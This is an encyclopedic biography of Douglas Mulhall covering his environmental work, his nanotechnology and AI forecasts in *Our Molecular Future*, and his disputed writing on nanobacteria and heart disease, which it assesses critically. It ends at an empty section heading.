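# Douglas Mulhall: career and works of the author of Our Molecular Future

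## Environmental campaigning, broadcasting and work with Michael Braungart before 2000

Douglas Mulhall is an environmental researcher, journalist and former media executive. His best-known work is *Our Molecular Future* (2002), a popular book on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), robotics, genetics and artificial intelligence. According to his biographical notes, he had earlier worked with Greenpeace, in Ukrainian television and at the Hamburg institutes of the German chemist Michael Braungart.

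Most public information about Mulhall's earlier career comes from the short biographies printed with his work. Authors usually supply or approve these notes, so they are good evidence of how Mulhall describes himself but weaker evidence of what he did, especially where they give job titles or claim he was the first to do something. An old Wikipedia article adds further details but cites few sources for them. Publications under his own name are more reliable evidence because their title pages establish authorship. Histories of the organisations he worked for can establish that a project existed and roughly when, but not who ran it.

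### Greenpeace and Chernobyl

Mulhall's biographical record begins with his work at the Co-operative Union of Canada, the national association of English-speaking Canada's co-operatives, which merged into a successor body in 1987. No independent record of his work there has been found.

*Breaking the Nuclear Chain* is a Greenpeace film from 1984. The biographical notes alone do not establish what Mulhall did on it, though a screen credit or catalogue entry would. The nuclear chain is the series of industrial steps that leads from a uranium mine to a reactor or a warhead. Miners extract the ore, mills concentrate it, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that readily sustains a chain reaction. Canada was a large exporter of uranium, and some of its uranium went to the Soviet Union for enrichment before reaching Western power stations. Greenpeace campaigners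 in Canada thought it strange that a member of NATO did not even know where the Soviet plant was.

The Chernobyl project itself has a better independent record. *Who we are*, Greenpeace's history of its work in Ukraine, dates the launch of "Greenpeace Children of Chornobyl" (the Ukrainian spelling) to 1989. Greenpeace planned to set up a hospital with modern medical technology for children affected by the 1986 reactor accident. With no such hospital open, it equipped a laboratory in an existing children's hospital in Kyiv and later gave the laboratory to the city. A paediatrician and laboratory technicians screened children there for blood deficiencies, and Canadian doctors helped to train their Ukrainian counterparts. Greenpeace and other environmental groups also set up a separate laboratory to test soil, food and water for radioactive contamination.

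This Greenpeace history confirms the project and a Canadian connection, which is consistent with Mulhall's Canadian career. It names no staff, so it does not confirm the role described in the author notes.

The historian Kate Brown is more critical of the foreign relief effort. According to MIT's summary (2019) of her book *Manual for Survival*, organisations from the Red Cross to Greenpeace tried to help the victims after 1991 but ran into post-Soviet political circumstances they did not understand. Such difficulties might explain why the planned hospital was reduced to a laboratory, but Greenpeace gives no reason for the change and had started work two years before the Soviet Union broke up.

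### ICTV

Mulhall's notes also link him to ICTV, a commercial television network in Ukraine. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, ICTV was founded in 1991 by the Ukrainian broadcasting concern BRT and Story First Communications, a private Russian company first registered in the United States. Media Ownership Monitor, a project that tracks who owns news outlets, gives the founding year as 1992. The dates may mark different events, such as the partners' agreement and the company's registration.

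Peter Gerwe, an American who also founded the Russian network CTC, headed the StoryFirst group. In The Moscow Times' *CTC Network Challenges Russian TV Giants*, Gerwe spoke of a "billion-dollar company" working across the former Soviet republics and Eastern Europe, at a time when CTC spent just $7 million a year on programmes. A business with foreign money and such large plans had good reason to hire people with Western media experience. That makes a post for Mulhall plausible, but the ownership records don't confirm it, because they list companies and not the people who managed the network day to day. If he helped to start ICTV, he most likely did so as an executive or adviser to one of the partners rather than as its owner.

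### Braungart and the Hamburg institutes

Michael Braungart had also worked with Greenpeace. In *The Cradle to Cradle Movement*, Braungart (2020) recalled that he first analysed human breast milk to find out which industrial chemicals build up in the body. He then helped Greenpeace set up a chemistry section, and protested by swimming around ships that were dumping waste at sea. After a fire at the chemical company Sandoz poisoned a long stretch of the Rhine in 1986, Braungart and other activists climbed a chimney at another chemical company, Ciba-Geigy. It was cold and dangerous, and the company offered to let them climb back up in the morning if they came down for the night. When the protest ended, the company told them it was interested in sustainability. Braungart says he began to turn from protest to solutions around this time.

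Braungart left Greenpeace and founded the Environmental Protection Encouragement Agency (EPEA), a research and consulting institute in Hamburg. He dates this to 1988, but E Magazine's *Michael Braungart*, a profile and interview, gives 1987 and adds that his Greenpeace connections helped him to do it. EPEA at first worked mostly for campaigning and other non-governmental organisations. Chemical companies then began to approach it, arguing that anyone who wanted solutions would have to work with industry.

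According to his biographical notes, Mulhall worked at EPEA and the Hamburg Environmental Institute, both connected with Braungart. The two men could have met through Greenpeace. Braungart does not mention Mulhall in either of his interviews, so they cannot confirm Mulhall's titles or dates. The omission is only weak evidence against Mulhall's account, because both interviews are short and Braungart spends them discussing ideas, clients and his best-known co-author, the American architect William McDonough.

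### Cradle to Cradle

When Mulhall encountered the idea in Hamburg, Braungart called it the Intelligent Product System. After moving to the United States, Braungart opened an EPEA office in New York and held an "Intelligent Product party", with invitations printed on a prototype of a compostable nappy. He and his colleagues then renamed the system Cradle to Cradle, partly because the phrase was catchy. He and McDonough founded a design consultancy, McDonough Braungart Design Chemistry, in 1994 by Braungart's recollection and in 1995 according to E Magazine. They published the book *Cradle to Cradle* in 2002.

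Cradle to Cradle is a design approach in which the designer chooses every material in a product so that it can return safely to nature or be reused by industry. Laundry detergent, for example, goes down the drain with every wash, and some of it inevitably reaches rivers and soil. Braungart therefore wants chemists to design it as a "biological nutrient", a substance that living things can break down and use as part of the biological cycle. The washing machine's steel, copper and plastic remain when the motor fails, so they belong to the technical cycle, in which materials go back to a factory and keep their quality.

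Braungart also proposed that customers pay for the use of some products instead of owning them. He told E Magazine that he had identified 4,360 different chemicals in a television set, and asked whether anyone really wanted to own that chemical waste or just wanted to watch television. He classed televisions, washing machines and cars as "service products". If customers pay for clean clothes and the manufacturer keeps the washing machine, the manufacturer has a reason to build one that is cheap to take apart.

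A designer can reduce the harm a product does without making its materials easier to recover, or the reverse. A new washing machine might use less electricity and water and have half as much of a toxic additive in its plastic casing. These are real gains while the machine runs, but at the scrapyard a shredder may still mix copper into the steel and one plastic into another, and whatever a factory makes from the mixture will be a poorer material than the original. *Cradle-to-cradle design* (Braungart, McDonough and Bollinger, 2007) calls this "downcycling". One of its examples is the kitchen countertop made from recycled plastics. The manufacturer has blended materials that nobody can separate again, so the countertop only delays their disposal in a landfill. Metals such as copper, nickel and manganese likewise lose their separate value when recyclers melt them together. A washing machine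 built for recovery might even look more harmful than the new model, because it could have heavier parts, each made of a single metal and held together by screws.

Braungart and colleagues accept lavish use of materials and short product lives, provided that the materials remain resources. They even accept toxic materials in a closed system that maintains the materials' quality. In their view, reducing consumption is an improvement only if it helps bring about cycles that preserve materials in this way.

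They cite aluminium as evidence that efficiency fails by itself. Between 1991 and 2000 the energy needed to produce a tonne of it fell by 10%, while world production rose by more than 40%, so total energy use rose by about a quarter (0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26). They call this a rebound effect, meaning that the efficiency itself caused the extra production, but the figures show only that output grew faster than efficiency. Without the improvement, the same output would have taken 40% more energy than in 1991 instead of 26% more. Their other example is East Germany, whose inefficient industry, they write, protected the environment better than West Germany's efficient one. They give no measurements for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the severe air pollution that East Germany produced by burning brown coal.

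The argument about recoverability does not depend on either example, but it leaves open how anyone can tell a good cycle from a bad one. Braungart complained in 2020 that the PVC industry turns old window frames, cadmium and lead included, into new ones and calls the result a circular economy (an economy that keeps products and materials in use at high value instead of discarding them). He objects that the recyclers dilute the toxic metals into new products, which spreads the metals instead of containing them. A window maker could answer that turning old frames into new ones is the closed loop he had asked for. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what the old frames contain, and Mulhall's later research addressed this need for information.

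### The "Criteria" paper

Mulhall's most direct contribution to these ideas before 2000 was probably "Criteria for Sustainable Development of Products and Production", a paper that the old Wikipedia article credits him with co-writing. The article dates it to 1993 in one place and 2003 in another, but 1993 is much more likely. Braungart's group was still working out general rules for products that year, and "sustainable development" was a popular term after the 1992 United Nations conference on the subject in Rio de Janeiro. By 2003 Braungart and McDonough had published Cradle to Cradle, and a paper on the same subject would almost certainly have used that name. The 1993 date is still only inferred, and the Wikipedia article is too weak a source to establish the year or everyone who wrote the paper. A journal's table of contents would settle both.

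### O Instituto Ambiental

According to the same article, Mulhall co-founded O Instituto Ambiental ("The Environmental Institute") in Brazil in 1993 with Braungart, Katja Hansen and others. The institute worked on sewage, which extended the biological cycle from the design of detergents to the treatment of waste water. Its systems were meant to recover what the water carries, mainly nitrogen and phosphorus, which farmers otherwise buy as fertiliser, whereas conventional treatment aims to make the water harmless enough to release.

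In biological systems of this general type, sewage first enters a closed, oxygen-free tank called a digester. Bacteria break down fats, proteins and carbohydrates into simple acids, and other microbes turn those acids into methane and carbon dioxide. The methane can be used as cooking fuel. Much of the carbon leaves the water as gas, but most of the nitrogen and phosphorus stays behind, partly dissolved as ammonium and phosphate and partly in the sludge at the bottom.

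The liquid then flows into shallow ponds. Algae and floating plants take up the ammonium and phosphate as they grow, and by day they release oxygen, which lets a second group of bacteria consume the organic matter left by the digester. Some systems add fish, which feed on the algae. Workers harvest the plants and use them as compost or animal feed. They can also treat the sludge and spread it on fields. Nutrient recovery depends on the harvest, since plants left to die in the pond rot and release their nutrients back into the water.

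Clean water at the outlet does not prove that a plant of this kind has recovered any nutrients. Nitrogen can escape into the air as a gas, and phosphorus can settle into mud that nobody digs out. Recovery is better measured by dividing the mass of each nutrient in the harvest by the mass that came in with the sewage. A plant with a clean outflow and a low ratio has made the sewage less harmful but lost most of the nutrients. The materials in an efficient washing machine can be lost in a similar way if it ends up as mixed scrap.

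Digestion also has safety limits. It removes many disease-causing organisms but not all, and it cannot destroy heavy metals, which end up in the sludge or the water. A household that pours cadmium or a long-lived solvent down the sink can spoil the fertiliser even if the ponds work well.

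## The turn to nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, 2000 to 2006

*Our Molecular Future* (2002), on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, was far removed from Mulhall's earlier work on sewage and detergents. His reasons for taking up these subjects do not appear in his author notes or in the published summaries of his interviews. The publisher's note, as listed by the American bioethics centre CBHD, describes him as a sustainable development specialist and technology journalist who had managed institutes working on water recycling and flood prevention and had written for *The Futurist* and *Nanotechnology* magazine. Publishers Weekly added in its review that he headed an environmental software consultancy.

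In the Foresight Institute's *Molecular recycling a difficult goal*, an exchange of messages from 2004, Mulhall recalled that "some years ago" he had urged the institute to study how people would take nanotechnology products apart, and had offered to do the work himself. Foresight is a Californian organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology. His remark suggests that he probably came to the field with the question that had occupied Braungart's institutes in Hamburg: what happens to a product's materials after use. He reportedly also wrote an essay for Foresight on "nanoecology", the overlap between nanotechnology and ecology. Podcast notes to The Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002* (2025) call him one of the first journalists to describe it, but offer no evidence.

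### Molecular nanotechnology

Mulhall was mainly interested in molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects and machines by placing atoms and molecules precisely. The American engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Many products sold as nanotechnology have little to do with Mulhall's book. *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 Physics World essay, gives stain-resistant trousers and better sun creams as examples.

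In a radio interview summarised in the Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002*, Mulhall listed three requirements he took from Drexler: engineers must be able to move individual atoms, build molecular machines that copy themselves, and assemble small machines into larger ones. Scientists could already do the first with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine metal tip can drag an atom across a surface.

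Copying is on the list because a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single machine that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. If the machine instead built a copy of itself in an hour, and every machine did the same each hour, there would be 2⁴⁰ machines, about a trillion, after 40 hours. Together they could build the gram in under 13 hours. The same arithmetic lies behind "grey goo", Drexler's name for self-copying machines that escape control and consume the living world.

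The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, doubted that anyone could build such a machine. He and Drexler argued over his two objections in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. The "fat fingers" objection is that a machine's gripping arms are also made of atoms, so enough arms to control a reaction would not fit into the tiny space where it happens. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom would bond to the arm and not come off. Drexler denied that his machines needed fingers of this kind. In a reaction he proposed, a tool carries a small carbon fragment to a surface, where the fragment bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its remaining bonds to the fragment, and pulls to break the last. On paper, this solves the sticking problem for one reaction, but it falls far short of a machine that can make anything.

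An essay in Physics World raised a different difficulty: engineering designs do not work when shrunk to a very small size. As an object gets smaller, viscosity matters more and momentum less, so moving through water becomes like moving through treacle. Molecules also strike the object constantly from all sides, making its parts shake and bend (Brownian motion), and surface forces make it stick to whatever it touches. Drexler's rigid gears and bearings need close tolerances, which are hard to keep in these conditions. The essay identified no physical law against his approach but described it as the least likely to deliver results.

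Mulhall, like Drexler, answered such doubts by pointing to living cells. He saw DNA as a natural template for assembly, and in a 2005 interview he described ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, as early versions of the molecular assembler. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines are possible, but they are soft, and they work by changing shape and using random jostling that would trouble a rigid machine. They are therefore better evidence for copying biology than for building miniature factories. According to the Art Bell Archive's *February 26, 2005*, Mulhall expected working assemblers within fifteen to twenty years, but that period has passed without one.

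### The argument of *Our Molecular Future*

*Our Molecular Future* opens with ASIMO, a humanoid robot that rang the opening bell of the New York Stock Exchange on 14 February 2002. Open Library's entry quotes the opening sentence in full and dates the hardback to July 2002, so Mulhall was still working on the text a few months before Prometheus Books published it.

Mulhall begins his forecast with manufacturing. He predicts that every home will have a desktop fabricator, rather like an ink-jet printer, that can make almost any object at almost no cost, and that cars and clothes will change colour on command. In an interview the next year, summarised in Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotech in Leaps and Bounds* (2003), he said that the result could be an "economy of overabundance", with too many goods instead of too few. A fabricator would cut the cost of labour and transport, but its owner would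 still have to pay for energy and raw materials, and probably for the designs, so the machine alone does not justify the claim of "almost no cost".

Nanotechnology is also supposed to shrink computer components and so multiply computing power. Mulhall expects this to produce robots that think independently, have emotions and reproduce. He calls them a new species, "Robo sapiens". In the July 2002 interview he said machines might surpass human intelligence by 2030.

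Mulhall's forecast of thinking robots depends on more than faster chips, since someone must also find a way to make a machine learn and reason. Publishers Weekly complained that he was not specific about this step. Still, his forecast for AI has proved much more accurate than his forecast for manufacturing. Greater computing power did turn out to be a large part of what AI needed, and it came from silicon chips made by refining existing methods, without molecular assemblers. The claims about reproduction and emotion are separate, since a machine could be highly intelligent without either.

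If robots of this kind arrive, people will have to decide whether they have rights. The question arises most naturally from the emotions Mulhall attributes to them, because a machine that can suffer may have a claim not to be mistreated. Intelligence alone raises more practical questions, such as who is responsible for the damage a robot does.

The book then turns to natural disasters, which are Mulhall's reason for going ahead with the new technologies. He fears massive earthquakes, tsunamis that could flood the whole east coast of North America, and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The book's description at Simon & Schuster, its distributor, adds that people do not cause many of these extremes, which may recur more often than anyone has thought. Mulhall argues that only the new technologies will let humans withstand them. In *The Futurist*, he justified accepting risky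 technologies by the need "to win the race against nature's next onslaught". His examples of protection included tsunami sensors spread across the ocean floor and molecular machines that would take apart an approaching asteroid.

In a widely read *Wired* essay in 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued for giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because he feared these technologies could make humans an endangered species. Mulhall argues, in effect, that giving up this research is also dangerous.

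That is a reasonable point, but whether it favours going ahead depends on how large the two dangers are. Asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs strike about once in 100 million years, or a chance of about one in a million per century. If a technology carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe per century, defence against such asteroids could not justify it. Earthquakes and tsunamis are a better justification because they are far more frequent. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, in a region without a proper warning system. But the United States was already placing conventional pressure sensors on the Pacific floor, so the Indian Ocean lacked investment and co-ordination rather than new technology. Asteroid defence has also begun with ordinary engineering. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft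 into it.

### Dangers from the technologies

Mulhall did not think the technologies were safe. In 2002 he told the radio host Art Bell that self-copying machines could in theory consume the world within weeks, but he also gave nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's counter-argument that resistance from the biological environment would limit a runaway swarm. Mulhall later considered this scenario, known as grey goo, unfeasible, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotechnology* (2005). Physics World agreed, because an artificial organism could overrun the biosphere only by outcompeting life that has had billions of years to adapt to it.

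Engineered viruses worried him more, because a small group could make one with fairly primitive equipment, whereas a nuclear weapon needs a large industrial plant that other governments can detect. This is his most convincing warning, since viruses already copy themselves and nobody has to invent an assembler first. The same warning also weakens his argument for pressing ahead, because wider access to the tools of genetics would let more people make such viruses.

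He also expected the desktop fabricator to cause economic harm. In the 2005 interview he said it could make whole industries obsolete overnight and destabilise economies that depend on mining or mass production. He considered this a greater danger than runaway machines. The abundance he had welcomed would therefore come as many people's incomes collapsed.

He seems to have been less troubled at this time by the prospect of something replacing humanity. In 2003 he said that humans might be the "stepping stone" to a new species that would live alongside them or take their place, perhaps within 50 years. In 2005 he contrasted a "Borg", in which one system controls everybody, with a rapid branching of the human species into different mixtures of human and artificial intelligence.

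### Reception

Publishers Weekly found the book entertaining but "not particularly thought provoking", and closer to science fiction than to science. Its reviewer thought Mulhall's exuberance did not make up for his repetition. In an annotation reprinted in Books.org's *Our Molecular Future*, Book News called his speculation "somewhat scattershot" but noted without complaint that natural disasters were a major theme.

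The evidence in the book's favour is weaker. According to the guest biography on Coast to Coast AM's *Douglas Mulhall* page, *New Scientist* put the book on its "must-read" list, but the biography includes no quotation from the magazine. The publisher also compared the book with Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, but as advertising.

The book did find an audience on *Coast to Coast AM*, an American late-night radio programme that gave it four episodes, according to the biography. In July 2002 Mulhall appeared after an item about a possible underwater complex near Cuba. According to Coast to Coast AM's *The Future of Nanotechnology*, he and Bell discussed immortality and whether people were already turning into cyborgs. The programme could bring him many listeners, but little scientific credit because it also covers UFOs and the paranormal.

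### The "Law of Disassembly"

Mulhall made his most practical proposal of these years in *Incorporate disassembly into every self-assembled nanotech product*, a column for the trade publication *Small Times* on 6 February 2004. Nanotechnologists had told him that their products would one day clean up the pollution left by older industries, but that this ability would have to be added later. He compared this with nuclear power, whose early supporters had expected to find the tools to deal with its waste later.

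He asked for two safeguards. One was a built-in limit on how fast assemblers copy themselves. His model was nanobacteria, which seemed to multiply over days instead of minutes or hours. These are tiny calcifying particles that some researchers then took for living things. The example fails if they were not alive, but a speed limit still makes sense. If one assembler and its copies doubled in number every hour, there would be more than a trillion after 40 hours. Doubling every three days would stretch that to four months, giving people time to notice and respond.

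The other safeguard was the "Law of Disassembly", under which every product of molecular nanotechnology should break down by at least one known route. An assembler might work in reverse and remove the product's atoms or molecules for reuse. A chemical trigger might make the material decay into harmless substances, as biodegradable packaging does. Or an incinerator might burn it cleanly, though Mulhall thought most existing incineration was an ecological disaster. Two of these routes correspond to Braungart's technical and biological cycles, and clearly show the influence of Cradle to Cradle. Mulhall wanted more research on both assembly and disassembly, not a moratorium.

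The column drew attention at once. A discussion titled *The Law of Disassembly* on Slashdot, a popular technology website, collected 195 comments. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, doubted Mulhall's statement that manufacturers were already making products that nobody could take apart in the ways he described, and she asked readers for examples. The exchange that followed is undated but appears among posts from early February 2004 on Foresight's news page.

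Mulhall replied that she had ignored a qualification. He had written that the products could not break down by "measurable pathways", meaning routes for tracing what each material turns into. He argued that incineration did not meet this test, partly because many materials never reach an incinerator. They wear off shoes and tyres or leach out of computers, then react with thousands of other substances. He asked how anyone would recover gold and other persistent nanoparticles, or gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that contains arsenic, from trillions of scattered products. He also repeated that the quantities were still small and their effects negligible.

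Peterson had asked for a product that nobody could dismantle, and Mulhall did not name one. She was probably right on the literal question, since a chemist can dissolve gallium arsenide in acid. Mulhall's reply supports a narrower claim, that no manufacturer had shown how it would recover such materials once they were in use everywhere. That claim matters more for the environment, because scattered material is hard to find and collect, even if it is easy to break down in a laboratory.

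Peterson then said that disassembly, which she called "molecular recycling", was the mirror image of the molecular assembler and a distant goal. She thought researchers should build the assembler first and use it to clean up afterwards. Mulhall did not accept the comparison. He pointed out that DNA directs an organism's growth, but when the organism dies its body does not decay by the same steps in reverse. A designer who counts on running assembly backwards may therefore find that the product cannot be taken apart that way.

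Foresight had shown little interest in such questions before. According to Mulhall, he once sent seed money to Foresight's sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, for research on self-limiting assembly in nature, but his cheque was returned.

### Superintelligence and the 2006 article

In July 2005 Mulhall spoke at a workshop in Vermont held by the Terasem Movement, an organisation interested in extending human life through technology. In 2006 *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* printed a version of his lecture as "The Risk/Benefit Yardsticks Were Just Moved Off the Field". It is his fullest known statement on AI, and he sounds more anxious in it than in his earlier interviews.

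Mulhall predicted superintelligence, meaning intelligence well above the human level, within 25 to 35 years, or between about 2030 and 2040. It might be machines, enhanced humans or combinations of the two. He called it both the greatest benefit and the greatest risk of the "posthuman" future. Several kinds might emerge together, some friendly to humans and others not, and they might go to war with one another.

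He compared the people of that time with the Incas, whom the Spanish conquered with better weapons and unfamiliar diseases, and with monkeys, which cannot grasp how humans think. Both comparisons show how a less capable group can lose control of its future, but neither is evidence that superintelligence will arrive on his schedule or behave like a conqueror. Mulhall also claimed that posthumanist writers had not considered a future in which something surpasses humanity, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had considered one in 1993. The "unfriendly" AI that Mulhall feared echoes the "Friendly AI" that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was discussing by 2001.

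According to his subtitle, the convergence of these technologies makes current models of risk assessment obsolete. Engineers usually estimate a risk by multiplying the chance of an accident by the harm it would do, and they take both figures largely from experience. Mulhall might have argued that this method fails for a superintelligence, because nobody has experience of one and it could also change every other risk. But he never makes this argument. He doesn't name an existing method of risk assessment, show where one fails or propose a replacement.

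Mulhall asks how superintelligent beings would judge humanity, and points to its dependence on oil, its mass slaughter of animals and a medical system that treats people only once they are badly ill. He argues that people should fix these problems quickly to show such beings that humans are "worth keeping around".

This plan is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Mulhall says humans will probably have no idea what the new beings think and no way to influence them. If so, nobody can know whether a world without oil or meat would impress them. Programmers may be able to give them ethics, as he hopes, but then most of the effort should go into that programming, and he says almost nothing about how to do it.

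The case for Mulhall's individual proposals does not depend on a superintelligent judge. He wanted to replace oil with solar power, and farmed meat with meat grown artificially. His evidence on solar power was weak, however. He relied on news reports about Nanosolar, a Californian company, and described its cell as about five times more efficient and cheaper than any on the market. Ordinary panels then turned roughly 15% of sunlight into electricity, so a cell five times as efficient would turn about 75% into electricity, above the theoretical limit of about 68% for cells in unconcentrated sunlight. Nanosolar closed in 2013, and the cheap solar power he had hoped for came from conventional silicon panels.

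In medicine, he proposed attacking calcification, the deposit of calcium phosphate in body tissue where it does not belong, which he linked to heart disease, cancer and ageing. He also had a political motive. He said that something would "inevitably" go wrong with nanotechnology, and that the public would be more forgiving if the technology had already saved lives. That may be sound public relations, but a successful heart treatment would not show whether a different nanoparticle damages the lungs.

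Mulhall said little about AI after 2006, and the only dated statement found from that period is one remark in a 2022 paper. An undated Coast to Coast AM programme page, *Nanotech Developments*, describes him discussing the "inevitability of self-aware computers". The Art Bell Archive's *October 22, 2015* records his return to Bell's show, where he discussed nanotechnology in medicine and energy. His more recent radio appearances have mostly concerned heart disease.

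## Books on calcification, heart disease and longevity, from 2004

Mulhall came to medical writing through his interest in tiny things that copy themselves. In his *Small Times* column of February 2004, he used nanobacteria as a natural model for assemblers that multiply slowly. Later that year, he and the biological engineer Katja Hansen, whom Wikipedia lists among the founders of the Brazilian institute, finished *The Calcium Bomb*, which treats the same particles as a cause of disease. In October, FoodNavigator's *A supplement solution to calcification?* announced the book for November, though Mulhall's references date it to 2005.

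In his article on risk, Mulhall (2006) proposed calcification as a target for nanotechnology and said that almost everyone has it by age 70.

### *The Calcium Bomb*

Hansen and Mulhall thought that calcium deposits in the arteries helped to cause heart disease, and that researchers had found what produced the deposits. Most cardiologists treated the deposits as a late result of the disease.

In 2005 Mulhall set out the argument in a long article, based on the book, for the alternative news magazine NEXUS. In 1988 the Finnish biochemist Olavi Kajander was trying to find out what was killing the cell cultures used to develop vaccines. He incubated supposedly sterile samples for more than a month and got a milky film of particles, which he later named nanobacteria. He and the microbiologist Neva Çiftçioğlu reported that the particles multiplied and coated themselves in calcium phosphate, the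 mineral that hardens arteries. Other researchers then reported them in kidney stones, diseased arteries and cancers. If the particles make the mineral and multiply, calcification is a kind of infection, and a drug that kills them ought to stop it.

Patients took the three-part treatment at home every evening. A suppository delivered 1,500 mg of EDTA, a compound that binds metal ions so that the body can excrete them (chelation therapy). Patients also swallowed 500 mg of the antibiotic tetracycline and a powder of vitamins, amino acids, enzymes and plant extracts. According to the company that sold the EDTA and the powder, EDTA stripped off the particle's mineral shell and tetracycline killed what was inside.

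Mulhall asked why health authorities ignored all this. His main answer was that the ingredients were old and cheap, so they would earn drug companies little. He acknowledged the critics' scientific objection that nobody could show how the treatment worked. He replied that doctors had saved patients by washing their hands long before they could identify the germs they were carrying. That reply is fair if the treatment works, and there was strong evidence that handwashing did. In Ignaz Semmelweis's maternity clinic in Vienna, the death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848, after he made doctors disinfect their hands.

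### The 2004 trial

The evidence for the heart treatment came mainly from *Calcification in coronary artery disease can be reversed by EDTA-tetracycline long-term chemotherapy* (2004), which the Florida cardiologist Benedict Maniscalco and colleagues published in *Pathophysiology*. They enrolled 100 patients with stable coronary artery disease and scanned their coronary arteries for calcium before and after four months of treatment. The calcium score fell in 44 of the 77 patients who finished, by an average of 14%, and stayed the same or rose in the other 33. Chest pain eased or disappeared in 16 of the 19 patients who had it.

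The trial had no control group, which matters because the 14% is an average for only the patients whose scores fell. The published abstract gives no average for all 77. Two scans of the same heart often differ by 10% or more, so some scores would fall without any treatment. If rises and falls were equally likely, about one trial in eight would show a fall in 44 or more of 77 patients. Coronary calcium normally increases with time, so the result is a little better than this calculation suggests, but measuring how much better would require an untreated group.

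The other improvements have the same weakness. Patients who expect relief often report less chest pain. The patients' blood fats also improved, but the powder contained niacin, which doctors had long used to improve blood fats.

Maniscalco and colleagues asked for further trials with matched controls. Hansen told FoodNavigator that the results were "amazing" but came from few patients. Nanobac, the Florida company that sold the supplements, warned investors in its *Prospectus Summary* that "the preliminary results may be incorrect". In NEXUS, Mulhall also mentioned the need for more studies, but he opened by telling readers that the approach was measurably reversing heart disease.

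Some of these people had commercial ties to the treatment. Technology Networks' *Nanobac Pharmaceuticals Signs LOI for the Acquisition of DNAPrint Genomics* names Maniscalco as Nanobac's co-chairman and chief medical officer, but does not establish whether he held those posts during the trial. Mulhall was connected with the company by 22 August 2006, when it listed him as its contact in a press release, *Nanobac Pharmaceuticals Films Stunning Details of Nanoparticles Using New Technology*, with a company e-mail address but no job title. The source for this is a copy of the release that a user called horstpaul posted on a German investors' forum.

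### What the particles were

In 2000 John Cisar and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health argued that nanobacteria were mineral crystals, which ordinary fats from cell membranes could seed. Mulhall objected that Cisar's group had grown its own particles and never examined Kajander's. He also argued that standard genetic tests might miss an unusual organism, as they had with a microbe from Icelandic volcanic vents.

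In *Nanobacteria Are Mineralo Fetuin Complexes* (2008), Raoult, Drancourt and colleagues answered the first objection by working with a strain that Kajander had supplied. They also partly answered the second. Enzymes that break down DNA and RNA of any sequence did not stop the particles from forming. Eight of their 22 genetic tests gave a result, but the sequences they could identify resembled those of known bacteria, and they suspected contamination.

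They did find fetuin, a blood protein that normally keeps calcium phosphate from crystallising. They concluded that the particles were lifeless clumps of mineral and protein that could seed more clumps.

Raoult and colleagues also tested the kinds of drug in the regimen on the particles. EDTA destroyed a layer of them within five seconds, but four antibiotics, two of them tetracyclines, had no significant effect at concentrations comparable with those in treated patients. The EDTA result does not show that the drug would clear an artery, because the researchers used it at 50 millimoles per litre. If all 1,500 mg from a suppository entered five litres of blood at once, the concentration would be about 1 millimole per litre.

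Two months later Jan Martel and John Young published a chemical explanation, which PhysOrg reported in *Nanobacteria* (2008). They could control how fast similar particles formed, and in what shape, by changing the supply of the ingredients of calcium carbonate, or limestone. In Scientific American's *The Truth about Nanobacteria* they described mineral particles that grew cell-like walls and seemed to divide. They also found that the antibodies Nanobac sold for detecting nanobacteria detected common blood proteins, in some cases cow proteins from the culture medium. All 77 patients in the 2004 trial had tested positive for nanobacteria, but that result means very little if Maniscalco's group used Nanobac's tests, as seems likely.

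Mulhall had argued that a particle need not be alive to cause disease, and gave prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, as an example. The laboratory work does not rule this out. In one of Raoult's experiments, 58% of human cells died after three days with the particles, against 22% without them, but only when the culture contained little serum. Young and Martel thought the particles were more likely to be a by-product than a cause of disease. In their account, blood proteins bind stray minerals and help the body clear them, and deposits form when there is more mineral than the proteins can handle. Young, Martel and colleagues gave further evidence by making identical particles from serum and added minerals, as reported in *Putative Nanobacteria Represent Physiological Remnants and Culture By-Products of Normal Calcium Homeostasis* (2009).

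Tetracycline therefore has nothing to kill. Mulhall had noted that it also binds calcium, so it could still have some effect on a deposit, but an antibiotic would be an odd choice for that purpose.

### The 2010 review

Mulhall's next work on the subject was much more conventional. *Role of extracellular membrane vesicles in the pathogenesis of various diseases* (Anderson, Mulhall and Garimella, 2010) reviewed other researchers' findings for the pathology journal *Laboratory Investigation*. H. Clarke Anderson, the first author, was a pathologist known for his work on how bone mineral begins to form.

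Membrane vesicles are small bubbles, 30 to 1,000 nanometres across, that come from cells. Each has an active outer membrane that can keep the chemical conditions inside different from those outside, so a cell can use vesicles to carry out tasks at a distance. In growing bone, vesicles called matrix vesicles collect calcium and phosphate until the first crystals appear. The same process in an artery wall would produce a harmful deposit.

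The vesicles overlap with nanobacteria in size, and both could explain how calcification starts. But in *The Calcium Bomb* the cause is a self-copying particle that infects the body, whereas the body's own cells produce vesicles, which do not reproduce, so there is no infection to cure. Anderson and colleagues are also more cautious in their review. They write that vesicles "seem to have a significant role" in selected diseases, including atherosclerosis, arthritis and cancer, and that the number in the blood is a good predictor of how severe several diseases are. That number may be only a sign of damage, and the review does not present a treatment that reverses heart disease.

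### "Hidden stress" and NanobacTX

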